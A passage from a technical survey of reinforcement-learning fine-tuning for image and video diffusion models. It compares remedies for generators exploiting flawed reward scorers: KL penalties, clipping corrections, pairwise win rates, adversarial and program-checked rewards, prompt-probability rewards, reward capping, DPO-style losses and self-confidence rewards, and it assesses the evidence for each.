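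The correction prevented nearly all of any measurable damage in four of the five cases, but only about a third of it when Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval. People also preferred GRPO-Guard's images when they compared 100 pairs for each of the GenEval and text tasks. Some of the benefit may come from smaller updates, since GRPO-Guard used a third of the baseline's learning rate on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

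In an ablation on text rendering, removing the negative shift alone slowed the loss of quality considerably. Evening out the spread as well slowed it further, though learning was slightly slower. With TempFlow-GRPO's noise weighting, the reward rose faster but quality began to fall much earlier. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that no change to the clipping can correct a flaw in the reward model.

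### Paying for variety

GARDO's diversity term raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 in its GenEval run, above the original model's 21.84. DiverseGRPO, another method from 2025, groups the images for a prompt into clusters and gives a bonus to images in small clusters. It also strengthens the restraint in the early denoising steps, where the usual penalty is weakest. Passaro and colleagues use a term that depends on the whole set of generated images, and report up to 29% more diversity than KL-regularised baselines at the same reward.

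### What to adjust first

The papers on GARDO, DDRL and GRPO-Guard don't test the three methods against one another, so the following order rests on separate experiments:

| Symptom | First adjustment | If that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out quality falls after the reward has levelled off | Return to an earlier checkpoint | Add a KL penalty |
| Quality falls while a detector or text reward rises, with no penalty | Add a KL penalty, starting near Flow-GRPO's $\beta=0.004$ | Add a data loss, as in DDRL |
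| Different seeds give nearly the same image | Add a small KL penalty, such as 0.001 for PickScore | Weight positive advantages by diversity |
| The reward hardly rises and the penalty dominates the loss | Lower $\beta$, and use a guided reference model | Penalize only suspicious images, or reset the reference |
| Quality falls although the KL divergence is steady | Add a data loss | Change the reward |
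| No ratios reach the upper clipping limit | Correct the ratio, as in GRPO-Guard | Lower the learning rate |
| A style that the untrained model often used spreads to every prompt | Change the reward | Add a data loss with varied styles |

After any of these changes, the new run should be compared with the old one at the same reward score, because a stronger penalty also slows learning.

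## Building rewards that are harder to exploit

Restraining the generator leaves the reward's flaws in place. If a scorer rates a photorealistic portrait above the flat logo the prompt asked for, a KL penalty only limits how far the generator moves towards portraits. Developers can also change the score itself, and recent methods do this by comparing images in pairs, retraining the scorer while the generator trains, checking images with ordinary code, or limiting how much a high score counts.

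### Comparing images in pairs

GRPO's normalisation removes the size of score differences within a group. Four images that score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 get the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as images that score 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. If the scorer's typical error is 0.02, the ranking in the first group is mostly error, but that group changes the network as much as the second does.

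*Pref-GRPO* calls this an illusory advantage and shows that the gradient contains the factor $1/\sigma_r$, where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores. The factor is 89 for the first group and 4.5 for the second. The method therefore replaces scores with win rates. A vision-language model, UnifiedReward-Think, looks at every pair of images in a group of $G$ and picks the better one. The reward for image $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

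$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j)$$

*Pref-GRPO* argues that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1. But the algorithm normalises them too, so the wider spread makes no difference by itself. The four images above would have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and exactly the same advantages as before. Win rates do change the result when one score stands apart from the rest:

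| Score | Advantage from the score | Win rate | Advantage from the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | −0.78 | 0 | −1.34 |
| 0.81 | −0.57 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.82 | −0.36 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| 0.92 | 1.71 | 1 | 1.34 |

If an image owes its high score to oversaturated colour, using win rates instead of raw scores reduces its influence on training. The reduction is greater in larger groups. Among 24 images, a single outlier can have an advantage of up to 4.8 with raw scores, while the top image in a strict ranking gets only 1.66. But the oversaturated image still ranks first, and training will keep reinforcing it if the judge overrates saturated colour in every comparison.

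To separate the effect of win rates from the effect of a new judge, the researchers also converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. They trained FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. UniGenBench is the paper's own benchmark of 600 prompts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge:

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
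| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Switching from scores to win rates added 0.70 points on UniGenBench, and changing the judge added another 5.14. *Pref-GRPO* nevertheless concludes that the relative comparison is the key stabilising factor. Its main evidence is a set of sample images in which UnifiedReward's drift towards dark pictures was weaker with win rates.

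Sample images from the generator in the HPSv2 row are visibly oversaturated, but it beats the untrained model on three held-out scores (PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score). Higher values on those scores therefore can't show that Pref-GRPO avoided the same problem. The paper's human study doesn't show this either, because it tests how often Gemini agrees with people (83% of 400 judgements), not which generator people prefer.

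In another test, the researchers flipped 10% of the pairwise results at random, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. Random errors like these do less harm than a repeated bias towards one style.

Comparing every pair of images also slows scoring. With eight images per prompt, scoring took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3. With 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5, and a group of 24 would need 276 comparisons. A faster remedy for illusory advantages is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as GARDO does, or to skip groups whose scores vary by less than the scorer's usual error. *Pref-GRPO* argues that shrinking the advantages doesn't remove the scorer's bias, but using win rates doesn't remove it either.

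### Retraining the scorer alongside the generator

As training continues, the generator makes images that are increasingly unlike the ones its scorer learned from. Some of the clearest measurements of this come from video. Su, Han and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, trained Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on the gradient of a frozen reward model that scores noisy compressed video. They also kept the ordinary pretraining loss on real videos as a restraint. The motion, imaging and consistency measures come from VBench, an automatic benchmark for video:

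| Training step | Reward | Motion | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Reward model's score for real videos | Its score for generated videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

The motion score, the percentage of test videos with clear movement, fell by more than half while the reward rose. The scores for real videos hardly changed, so testing the reward model on real videos would not have revealed the problem. Subject consistency improved because a nearly still video changes little from frame to frame.

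Without the pretraining loss, the videos began to blur after about 15 updates and collapsed by 100. In another run with a frozen scorer, imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 60.0 while motion barely changed. A developer therefore can't predict from one run which aspect of the videos will get worse in the next.

An adversarial reward deals with this by continuing to train the scorer. The scorer learns to tell the generator's current images from a set of reference images, and the generator earns more for images that look like the references. With equal numbers of both and enough data, the best possible scorer outputs

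$$\ell(x)=\log\frac{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

Suppose vivid backgrounds appear in 5% of the reference images and 50% of the generated ones, and the images differ in no other way. A vivid background then scores $\ln(0.05/0.50)=-2.3$. The score returns to zero once the generator uses such backgrounds in 5% of its images. As an exploit spreads, it makes generated images easier to recognise, so the scorer starts to penalise it.

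However, the average of $\ell$ over generated images is the negative of their reverse KL divergence from the reference images. An ideal adversarial reward therefore measures how closely the generated images match the reference images, and a generator can maximise it by copying the reference set, including its faults. In practice, the scorer may also tell the two sets apart by traces that people can't see, such as those left by image compression.

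CoRe, the method in *CORE*, addresses this weakness with real videos of poor quality. For each prompt, the scorer sees a generated video and two real videos from a dataset of ranked pairs, all with the same amount of noise. The higher-ranked real video counts as preferred and the lower-ranked one as rejected. Its training loss is

$$\log\big(1+e^{\ell_{\text{generated}}-\ell_{\text{preferred}}}\big)+\tfrac12\log\big(1+e^{\ell_{\text{rejected}}-\ell_{\text{preferred}}}\big)$$

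The second term makes the scorer rank real videos by quality, so looking real isn't enough for a high score. The scorer gets ten updates for every update of the generator. The pretraining loss also restrains the generator, as does a term that pulls its videos' features towards those of the preferred real videos.

These additions matter because a retrained scorer can also fail. When Su and colleagues retrained the scorer without the feature term and gave the generator a fixed target score, motion rose to 89.7 by step 300 and then fell to 19.4 by step 750. With a higher learning rate, motion fell to 16.7 by step 450.

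CoRe raised the total VBench score from 83.96 to 84.92 and the total on a second benchmark, VBench-2.0, from 56.3 to 58.0. The reported gain is larger in the ablation, where CoRe averages 84.05 over six VBench measures after 600 steps, compared with 81.38 for the untrained model. But the appendix lists the results of all the runs, and none of them match CoRe's values. The two runs with the complete generator objective average only 81.0 and 81.4 at that step, no better than the untrained model. The simpler retrained scorer averaged 83.60 if training stopped at step 300. All these results come from automatic measures, without human ratings. The paper therefore gives much stronger evidence that frozen scorers fail than that CoRe fixes the problem.

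### Checking scenes with a program

Some requirements do not need a neural scorer. *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses scenes simple enough for ordinary code to check. A task generator places coloured circles, squares and triangles on a plain background, lists the relations between them, and turns some of these into a prompt. Because the generator starts from a finished scene, at least one correct picture exists for every prompt.

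To check a generated image, the program sorts pixels by colour, joins neighbouring pixels into objects and classifies their outlines. It then compares the objects' number, size and position with the prompt. For "left of", it subtracts the average horizontal position of the left-hand group from that of the right-hand group. With $d$ as this difference and $m$ as the required margin, the partial credit is

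$$q=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,d/m)\big)$$

Partial credit gives training something to reinforce before any image is fully correct, but it also lets a generator collect points for the easy parts of a prompt. The reward therefore multiplies the weighted sum of credits by penalty factors. If a prompt asks for three red circles to the left of two blue squares, and the image is correct except that the circles are on the right, the weighted sum is 0.85. The factor for a completely wrong relation is 0.25, which reduces the reward to 0.21. Another factor falls to zero if the image contains as many unrequested objects as requested ones, so a generator can't earn a high reward by scattering extra shapes.

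Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on 100,000 easy scenes. They also trained it on GenEval2, a newer version of GenEval with a vision-language judge, and on both together:

| Training reward | Program-checked scenes | GenEval | Text rendering | HPSv3 | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.028 | 0.616 | 0.476 | 7.689 | 0.929 | 5.517 |
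| Easy scenes | 0.283 | 0.729 | 0.587 | 8.275 | 1.114 | 5.483 |
| GenEval2 | 0.039 | 0.688 | 0.501 | 8.289 | 1.110 | 5.523 |
| GenEval2 and easy scenes | 0.218 | 0.718 | 0.532 | 8.511 | 1.155 | 5.533 |

Training on coloured shapes also improved pictures of ordinary objects. The model trained on easy scenes beat the GenEval2-trained model on GenEval, largely because it scored 0.150 higher on position and 0.103 higher on counting. Training on scenes as complex as those in the benchmark raised accuracy on the program-checked scenes further, to 0.466.

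People also judged the results. On 160 prompts from outside the synthetic scenes, the model trained on easy scenes won 71.6% of comparisons with the untrained model (95% interval 65.9% to 77.1%). Adding easy scenes to GenEval2 training gave a win rate of 58.6% over GenEval2 alone (interval 52.6% to 64.6%). This second, smaller gain is more relevant to a developer who already trains on a detector or a vision-language judge.

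The program recognises eight colours, three shapes and plain backgrounds, and it can't judge realism, lighting or style. After training on easy scenes alone, the generator drew the vase in one sample prompt as a flat shape without shading. Adding GenEval2 restored the shading. The program doesn't measure shading, so the flat look isn't an error on its part.

The program still makes errors. In an audit of generated images, it agreed with 454 of 508 clear human labels, or 89.4%. Agreement rose to 94.7% after Li and colleagues adjusted the program, but they adjusted and tested it on the same images, so its accuracy on new images may be lower. In one case, a purple circle faded into pink, and the program classified the remaining purple part as closer to a triangle. Errors like this are repeatable, so a generator could in principle learn to exploit them. They don't seem to have dominated training,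 since people preferred the trained model's images in 93.3% of comparisons on prompts for synthetic scenes.

### Predicting the prompt from the image

Most prompts describe things that code can't measure. Vision-language models can recognise many of them, and two methods use such models as scorers without collecting preference labels or training a reward model. They are Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, and Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Read It Back*, whose method is called SpectraReward. Both show the generated image to a frozen model and calculate how probable it finds each piece of the original prompt:

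$$r(x,c)=\frac1L\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log p(c_j\mid c_1,\dots,c_{j-1},x)$$

Here $c_j$ is the $j$-th of the $L$ tokens (words or parts of words) that count towards the score. If the image shows what the prompt describes, the prompt should be easy to predict. PromptEcho also gives the model an instruction such as "Describe this image in detail", while SpectraReward needs only the image.

Some words are predictable even without seeing the image, but that predictability adds the same amount to the score of every image made from the same prompt, so subtracting the group's average removes it.

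Asking the same kind of model for a rating worked much worse than using prompt probabilities. With PromptEcho's scorer, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, ratings raised Z-Image's GenEval accuracy from 75% to 76%, while prompt probabilities raised it to 82%. Qwen3-VL often gave every image in a group the same rating, which left no difference to learn from.

Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast with BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. Training lowered its GenEval score from 84.0 to 77.7 when the reward was a rating from 1 to 5, and to 83.1 when the reward was the probability of answering "yes" to a question about whether the image matched the prompt. Training with prompt probabilities raised the score to 89.5.

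The remaining benchmark results are also positive:

| Generator and method | GenEval before | GenEval after | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image, PromptEcho | 75 | 82 | Won 61.5% of comparisons with the untrained model, lost 34.7% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, PromptEcho | 74 | 79 | Won 53.3%, lost 37.0% |
| Z-Image, SpectraReward | 81.9 | 91.0 | GenEval2 rose from 30.6 to 49.7 |
| Qwen-Image, SpectraReward | 87.9 | 90.5 | GenEval2 rose from 32.4 to 60.1 |

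The papers measured different GenEval scores for the untrained Z-Image, so the table can't show which method is better. A larger scorer didn't always help. PromptEcho did better with a 32-billion-parameter scorer than with an 8-billion-parameter one, but in the BAGEL experiments, Qwen3-VL scorers with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters gave GenEval scores of 87.8, 88.3 and 86.8. Using BAGEL's own image-reading component as the scorer gave 89.5, which Huang and colleagues attribute to a better match between scorer and generator, though gaps this small could also come from random variation between runs.

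Averaging over all the words weakens the signal from a single mistake. If the model gives the word "two" a probability of 0.6 for a correct picture and 0.2 for a picture with the wrong number, and nothing else changes, the scores differ by $(\ln 3)/5=0.22$ for a prompt of five tokens, but only by 0.0037 for one of 300 tokens. PromptEcho's training captions are typically 200 to 400 words long, so small differences in the probabilities of the other words can easily outweigh a counting error. Huang and colleagues tried normalising each token's score separately, but found no consistent benefit.

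A generator might also exploit these rewards by writing the prompt into the picture, since readable words would make the prompt very easy to predict. A generator had already learned to write numbers for its vision-language judge in Black and colleagues' counting task. Neither paper checks for unrequested writing in its main experiments, although a text-recognition program could search for it with little compute.

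The prompt's probability is also a weak measure of realism or beauty. PromptEcho's main comparison would miss damage to either, because it instructs the judge, Gemini, to ignore both. Its test captions also come from the same model that supplies the reward. The main results of both papers rely on automatic judges, so they support better agreement with prompts but do not rule out a loss of visual quality.

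### Flattening and capping the score

Methods that follow the reward model's gradient can raise a score through tiny changes that people can't see. As Su and colleagues summarise it in their paper on CoRe, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) attributes reward hacking to such sharp, non-robust gradients. A common way to reduce sharpness is to use the lowest score near an image instead of the score of the image itself:

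$$r_{\text{flat}}(x)=\min_{\lVert u\rVert\le\rho}r(x+u)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla_x r(x)\rVert$$

Here $u$ is a small change to the image and $\rho$ is its maximum size. Suppose one image scores 0.90 with a gradient of length 4, and another scores 0.85 with a gradient of length 0.5. With $\rho=0.05$, their flattened scores are 0.70 and 0.825. The first image now ranks below the second because its high score depends on a precise pattern of pixel values.

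Flattening the reward does little to counter a broad preference for saturated colour, because slightly altered versions of a saturated image also score highly. It should also help less with policy gradients, which already average the reward over random changes to the image.

A cap also works against broad flaws. If the reward is $\min(r,u_c)$, an image gains nothing by scoring above the limit $u_c$. In the earlier example of colour saturation, true quality peaked when the proxy reached 2, so a cap of 2 would remove the incentive to add more colour. But the score a good image reaches depends on the prompt. A good flat logo might score 0.6 and a good portrait 0.9, so a single cap of 0.9 would still reward the generator for making the logo look like a portrait.

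*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* sets an upper limit on the reward for each prompt. A limit that is too low stops real improvement, while one that is too high has no effect.

CoRe stops rewarding a generated video once it scores as high as the preferred real video for the same prompt. In a small test, Su and colleagues compared this matched limit with a fixed target of 0.9, training from the same checkpoint for 100 steps. Scores stayed near 0.55, so the fixed target kept pushing the generator to score higher. With the matched limit, the reward contributed nothing to 44% of the generator's updates. The matched limit ended with higher scores for motion (69.4 against 56.9) and imaging quality (65.9 against 64.1), but a lower aesthetic score (59.2 against 61.2).

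Group normalisation can partly undo a cap. If three images reach a limit of 0.90 and the fourth scores 0.89, their advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the fourth image is penalised strongly for a difference of 0.01. A cap therefore works better without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Scoring sets of images

None of these changes stops a generator from repeating one good picture, because each image still gets its own score. Distribution-wise rewards, a design from July 2026, score a set of images instead. Such a reward can compare the set's features with those of varied reference images and increase as the two distributions become more alike. A generator that makes the same picture every time can't match a varied reference set, however good the picture is.

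The set's score still has to become an advantage for each image. One method removes an image and measures how much the set's score changes. Suppose half of the reference images are drawings, and the reward is

$$R=-(p-0.5)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of drawings in the generated set. With six photographs and two drawings, $R$ is −0.0625. Removing a photograph changes it to −0.0459, so each photograph contributes −0.017. Removing a drawing changes it to −0.1276, so each drawing contributes 0.065. Training would then favour drawings until the shares were equal, even if every picture had the same quality.

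The outcome depends on how the developer forms the sets. If a set mixes many prompts, it can look varied even if each prompt always produces the same picture. If it covers only one prompt, the developer needs a suitable range of reference images for that prompt, and a small set gives a noisy estimate of the distribution. As with other diversity measures, distortions or leftover noise may also count as variety.

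Passaro and colleagues report greater diversity at equal reward, which gives some support for set-level reward terms. A human test would have to show people several images for each prompt at once.

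## Training without an external reward model

Researchers call a training method "reward-free" for three different reasons. Diffusion-DPO and D3PO learn directly from people's choices between images, without first fitting a reward model. SPIN-Diffusion and FAIL imitate a collection of example images. SOLACE, CANDOR and IRIS maximise a reward, but they compute it from the generator's own predictions. DiffusionNFT isn't reward-free in any of these senses, because it avoids computing step probabilities but still needs a scorer. Prompt-probability rewards need no preference labels, but they need a second model.

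### From a choice between images to a loss

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method for training language models. DPO starts from the best trade-off between a reward and a KL penalty, $p^*(x\mid c)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\exp(r/\beta)$, and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,c)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

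The constant $Z(c)$ depends only on the prompt. DPO also assumes that people prefer image $x^w$ to image $x^l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x^w,c)-r(x^l,c)\big)$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The constant cancels in the difference. Putting the network in training in place of $p^*$ gives a loss that contains no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\Big)$$

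As in DDPO, the method replaces the probability of the finished image with that of the whole trajectory, whose logarithm is a sum over denoising steps. Images in a dataset come without trajectories, so the method adds noise to the finished image and treats the noisy copies as the intermediate images. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average over steps to be moved outside it, giving an upper bound that training can estimate from one random time $t$.

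For each image, let $e$ be the trained network's squared prediction error on a noisy copy minus the reference network's error on the same copy. In the velocity notation used here (the original predicts noise), the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_t\Big[-\log\sigma\big(-\kappa_t\,(e^w-e^l)\big)\Big],\qquad e=\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\text{ref}}(x_t,t,c)-v\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa_t$ combines $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the time. Before training, the two networks are identical, both values of $e$ are zero, and the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.5. Suppose that the trained network's error later falls from 0.32 to 0.30 on the preferred image and rises from 0.40 to 0.41 on the rejected one. With $\kappa_t=50$, the probability is then $\sigma(1.5)=0.82$. The strength of the update is proportional to one minus this probability, so it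 drops from 0.5 to 0.18.

### The same choice at every step

Diffusion-DPO spreads each choice over the whole denoising process. Every noisy copy of the preferred image counts as preferred, including a copy at $t=0.9$ that hides the fine detail people may have chosen it for. The strength of the update does vary with $t$, but it depends on how well the network already separates the two images at that time, not on which steps made one of them better. (SPO, by contrast, judges images separately at each step, but needs a scorer to do it.)

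D3PO applies one choice to the actual steps of a trajectory. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, treat denoising as a chain of decisions, as DDPO does. The generator makes two images from the same initial noise in 20 steps, and a person picks the better one. The algorithm then applies the DPO loss to each pair of steps separately:

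$$\mathcal{L}_t=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-\Delta t}\mid x^l_t,c)}\Big)$$

Training step by step saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that a loss on the complete trajectory would take more than 100 gigabytes. To justify the step-by-step approach, they assume that every step of the preferred image is better than the matching step of the other image. Flow-GRPO makes much the same assumption when it gives every step of an image the same advantage.

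D3PO's derivation also leaves out a normalising constant that depends on the noisy image. The constant cancels at the first step, where both trajectories start from the same noise, but not at later steps, where the noisy images differ. The missing term is the difference between the two noisy images' values under a KL-regularised version of $V$. If a lucky early step improves one image, D3PO therefore also credits the later steps for an advantage that existed before them.

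D3PO still learned useful behaviour. To make images match their prompts better, Yang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, each with 4,000 prompts and two images per prompt, using feedback from 16 people. Five other people then compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred D3PO's image 55.7% of the time, against 18.7% for reward-weighted training, 14.7% for the untrained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 11% for ordinary training on the preferred images. D3PO also reduced the share of deformed hands, a fault that had no reliable automatic scorer.

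In another test, D3PO learned only from which of two images scored higher, with scores based on either the LAION aesthetics predictor or file size. It performed nearly as well as DDPO, which used the scores themselves. D3PO did not train a reward model in these runs, but those that used the aesthetics predictor still optimised for its scores and could inherit its flaws.

### What a set of choices can and can't prevent

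DPO avoids the biases of a learned reward model, as *RealDPO* (2025) points out. With a fixed dataset, nothing scores the generator's new images, so the generator can't exploit a scorer's errors on images unlike those it was trained on. But nothing penalises a new kind of distortion either. The images in Pick-a-Pic, the usual dataset, came from other generators, so a fault peculiar to the model being trained may not appear there. And if people tended to choose vivid colour, training on their choices pushes the generator towards it, with or without a reward model.

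The loss also depends only on the difference between the two images' values of $e$. In the example above, $e$ was −0.02 for the preferred image and 0.01 for the rejected one. Values of 0.01 and 0.04 give the same loss, although the network has become worse at predicting both images. The loss doesn't determine which images gain the probability that these two lose.

Preference data can be overfitted too. Suppose ten people judge a pair and seven choose the same image. The average loss is lowest when the network gives that choice a probability of 0.7, which puts the number inside $\sigma$ at 0.85. If only one person judges the pair, the loss keeps falling as that number grows, and $\beta$ sets no upper limit on it. Similar pairs with opposite labels limit this growth at first, but a large network can eventually memorise individual pairs. Held-out choices and early stopping are therefore as important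 here as when training on a reward model.

Collecting new choices on the current generator's images, as D3PO does, addresses unfamiliar faults, but people have to keep judging images throughout training. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that a reward model can be wrong about what people want, but it can also score new prompts and be reused in several training runs.

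Later methods loosened the data requirements and changed the loss. According to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025), Diffusion-KTO learns from single images instead of pairs, and DSPO derives its loss from score matching, a way of training diffusion models, rather than adapting one used for language models.

### Imitating a set of images

Many datasets have only one image for each prompt, so they contain no preferences between images to learn from. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, introduce SPIN-Diffusion, which treats the dataset image as preferred and an image made by a frozen copy of the generator for the same prompt as rejected. The loss has the same form as in Diffusion-DPO, with the frozen copy as the reference. After each round, the trained network becomes the new frozen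 copy and makes new rejected images.

Yuan and colleagues prove that, for the approximate loss they use in practice, the frozen copy is optimal if the generator already matches the dataset's distribution, so training has nothing left to change. SPIN-Diffusion has no separate scorer to exploit, but because the dataset is its target, its ideal generator reproduces the dataset's faults as often as they occur there. It doesn't solve credit assignment either, because it treats every noisy copy of a dataset image as better than every noisy copy of a generated one.

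Real photographs would be a natural target, but the experiments used the preferred images from Pick-a-Pic. People had chosen these images, and two other generators had made them, one of which was an early version of the larger SDXL. The method avoids the rejected images but still relies on the choices. Yuan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and made five images for each of 500 test prompts, keeping the one with the highest average score:

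| Training | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.20 | 0.2699 | 0.816 | 5.77 |
| Ordinary training on the preferred images | 21.45 | 0.2749 | 1.105 | 5.95 |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 21.89 | 0.2753 | 1.050 | 5.89 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 1 | 21.67 | 0.2728 | 1.013 | 6.12 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 2 | 21.96 | 0.2751 | 1.109 | 6.24 |
| SPIN-Diffusion, round 3 | 22.00 | 0.2759 | 1.124 | 6.25 |

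The third round of SPIN-Diffusion is best on every measure, but ordinary training on the same images gives almost the same HPS and ImageReward. SPIN-Diffusion's clearest lead is in the aesthetic score, which accounts for about 65% of its advantage over the retrained Diffusion-DPO in the paper's overall average. The aesthetic score is also the least convincing measure, because it matched people's choices only 51.9% of the time when Yuan and colleagues tested the four scores on 500 prompts, compared with 61.5% for HPS and 62% for ImageReward.

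FAIL (2026) uses adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator has the same function as the retrained scorer in an adversarial reward. SPIN-Diffusion computes its discriminator from the ratio between the new generator's probabilities and the old generator's, so it needs no separate discriminator network. A separate discriminator is more flexible, but it reintroduces a learned score and has the weaknesses of any adversarial reward.

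### Rewarding the generator's confidence

Intrinsic rewards need neither choices nor example images. Kim and Cho (2026), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards*, propose SOLACE, which scores an image by how well the generator can recover noise added to it. The algorithm takes a finished image $x_0$ (in compressed form), mixes it with known noise $\epsilon$, and asks the network for a prediction. The velocity it predicts, plus the image, is an estimate of the noise. With eight noise samples at each of five times, the reward is

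$$S(x_0,c)=-\frac15\sum_t\log\Big(\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\lVert v_\theta(x_t^{(k)},t,c)+x_0-\epsilon^{(k)}\rVert^2\Big)$$

Kim and Cho hoped that images that match the prompt and look realistic would be easier for a pretrained generator to denoise. An average error of 0.20 gives a score of 1.61, and an error of 0.25 gives 1.39. The training code normalises the scores at each time across the batch. SOLACE then trains the generator with Flow-GRPO, using $S$ as the terminal reward.

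The squared error in this formula is the pretraining loss, measured on the generator's own image. The pretraining loss bounds an image's negative log-likelihood, so SOLACE roughly rewards the generator for images it already gives a high probability. Such a reward can sharpen what the model has learned, but high probability is only a proxy for image quality.

Kim and Cho report that SOLACE raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.65 to 0.71 and its text-rendering score from 0.61 to 0.67. Preference scores hardly changed, with PickScore going from 22.34 to 22.41. In a study with 40 participants and about 3,600 responses, people preferred SOLACE's images to the original model's for realism and for agreement with the prompt. The measured diversity of images for the same prompt stayed level.

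SOLACE still gives one reward per image, based on the average of errors measured at several timesteps. Kim and Cho tried using these measurements as separate rewards for the steps, but this reached only 0.67 on GenEval and 0.60 on text rendering, so they kept the average. Scoring is also slow because it takes 40 predictions per image, twice the 20 network calls needed to generate a training image with guidance.

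### The claim to avoid reward hacking

Kim and Cho state that SOLACE improves images without reward hacking and can repair some of the damage from external rewards. Their ablations contradict the first claim by showing that the generator can exploit the reward. When they trained on more than the last 60% of denoising steps, or generated the training images without classifier-free guidance, confidence rose sharply and the images became blank or textureless, because noise is easy to recover from a blank image. The KL penalty alone didn't prevent this collapse, but the final settings avoid it.

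Kim and Cho tested the repair by using SOLACE to continue training a generator already trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore. GenEval rose from 0.54 to 0.77, but PickScore fell from 23.50 to 22.73. The model's PickScore was 22.34 before either round of training, so SOLACE removed about two-thirds of the gain from Flow-GRPO. Kim and Cho describe this as a mild trade-off.

A later test doesn't confirm the improvement in GenEval. *CANDOR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) measured the public versions of the same two generators and got 0.75 before SOLACE and 0.72 after it. PickScore fell from 23.47 to 22.70, much as Kim and Cho had found. The two papers' GenEval results differ mainly in the starting score. Kim and Cho's figure of 0.54 also appears in the earlier DiffusionNFT comparison, so they may have taken it from there instead of measuring it under their own conditions.

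### Why easy images score well

Lee and colleagues also question what the confidence score measures. A flat background or an object without texture is easy to denoise whether or not the prompt asked for it. This is a serious problem in GRPO because differences in complexity between images in a group can determine their advantages. Kim and Cho had supported their reward by showing that confidence increases with guidance and more denoising steps. This compares sampling settings and doesn't show whether better images in a group receive higher rewards.

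To find out, Lee and colleagues made 16 images for each test prompt and formed pairs in which one image was more correct than the other, according to GenEval or the text reader. They measured complexity by the size of the image saved as a PNG file. A score that ignores correctness would rank the better image higher in 50% of pairs:

| Measure | GenEval | Text rendering |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of confidence with complexity | −0.75 | −0.74 |
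| Better image ranked higher by confidence | 48% | 51% |
| Correlation of CANDOR's score with complexity | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Better image ranked higher by CANDOR's score | 60% | 63% |

Confidence therefore strongly favours simple images and is almost no help in identifying which image follows the prompt. Its correlation with the same score computed without any prompt was 0.999.

CANDOR uses that finding to build a different reward. It measures the error twice, with the prompt $c$ and with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, on the same noisy copies:

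$$D(x_0,c)=\log\mathrm{MSE}(\varnothing)-\log\mathrm{MSE}(c)$$

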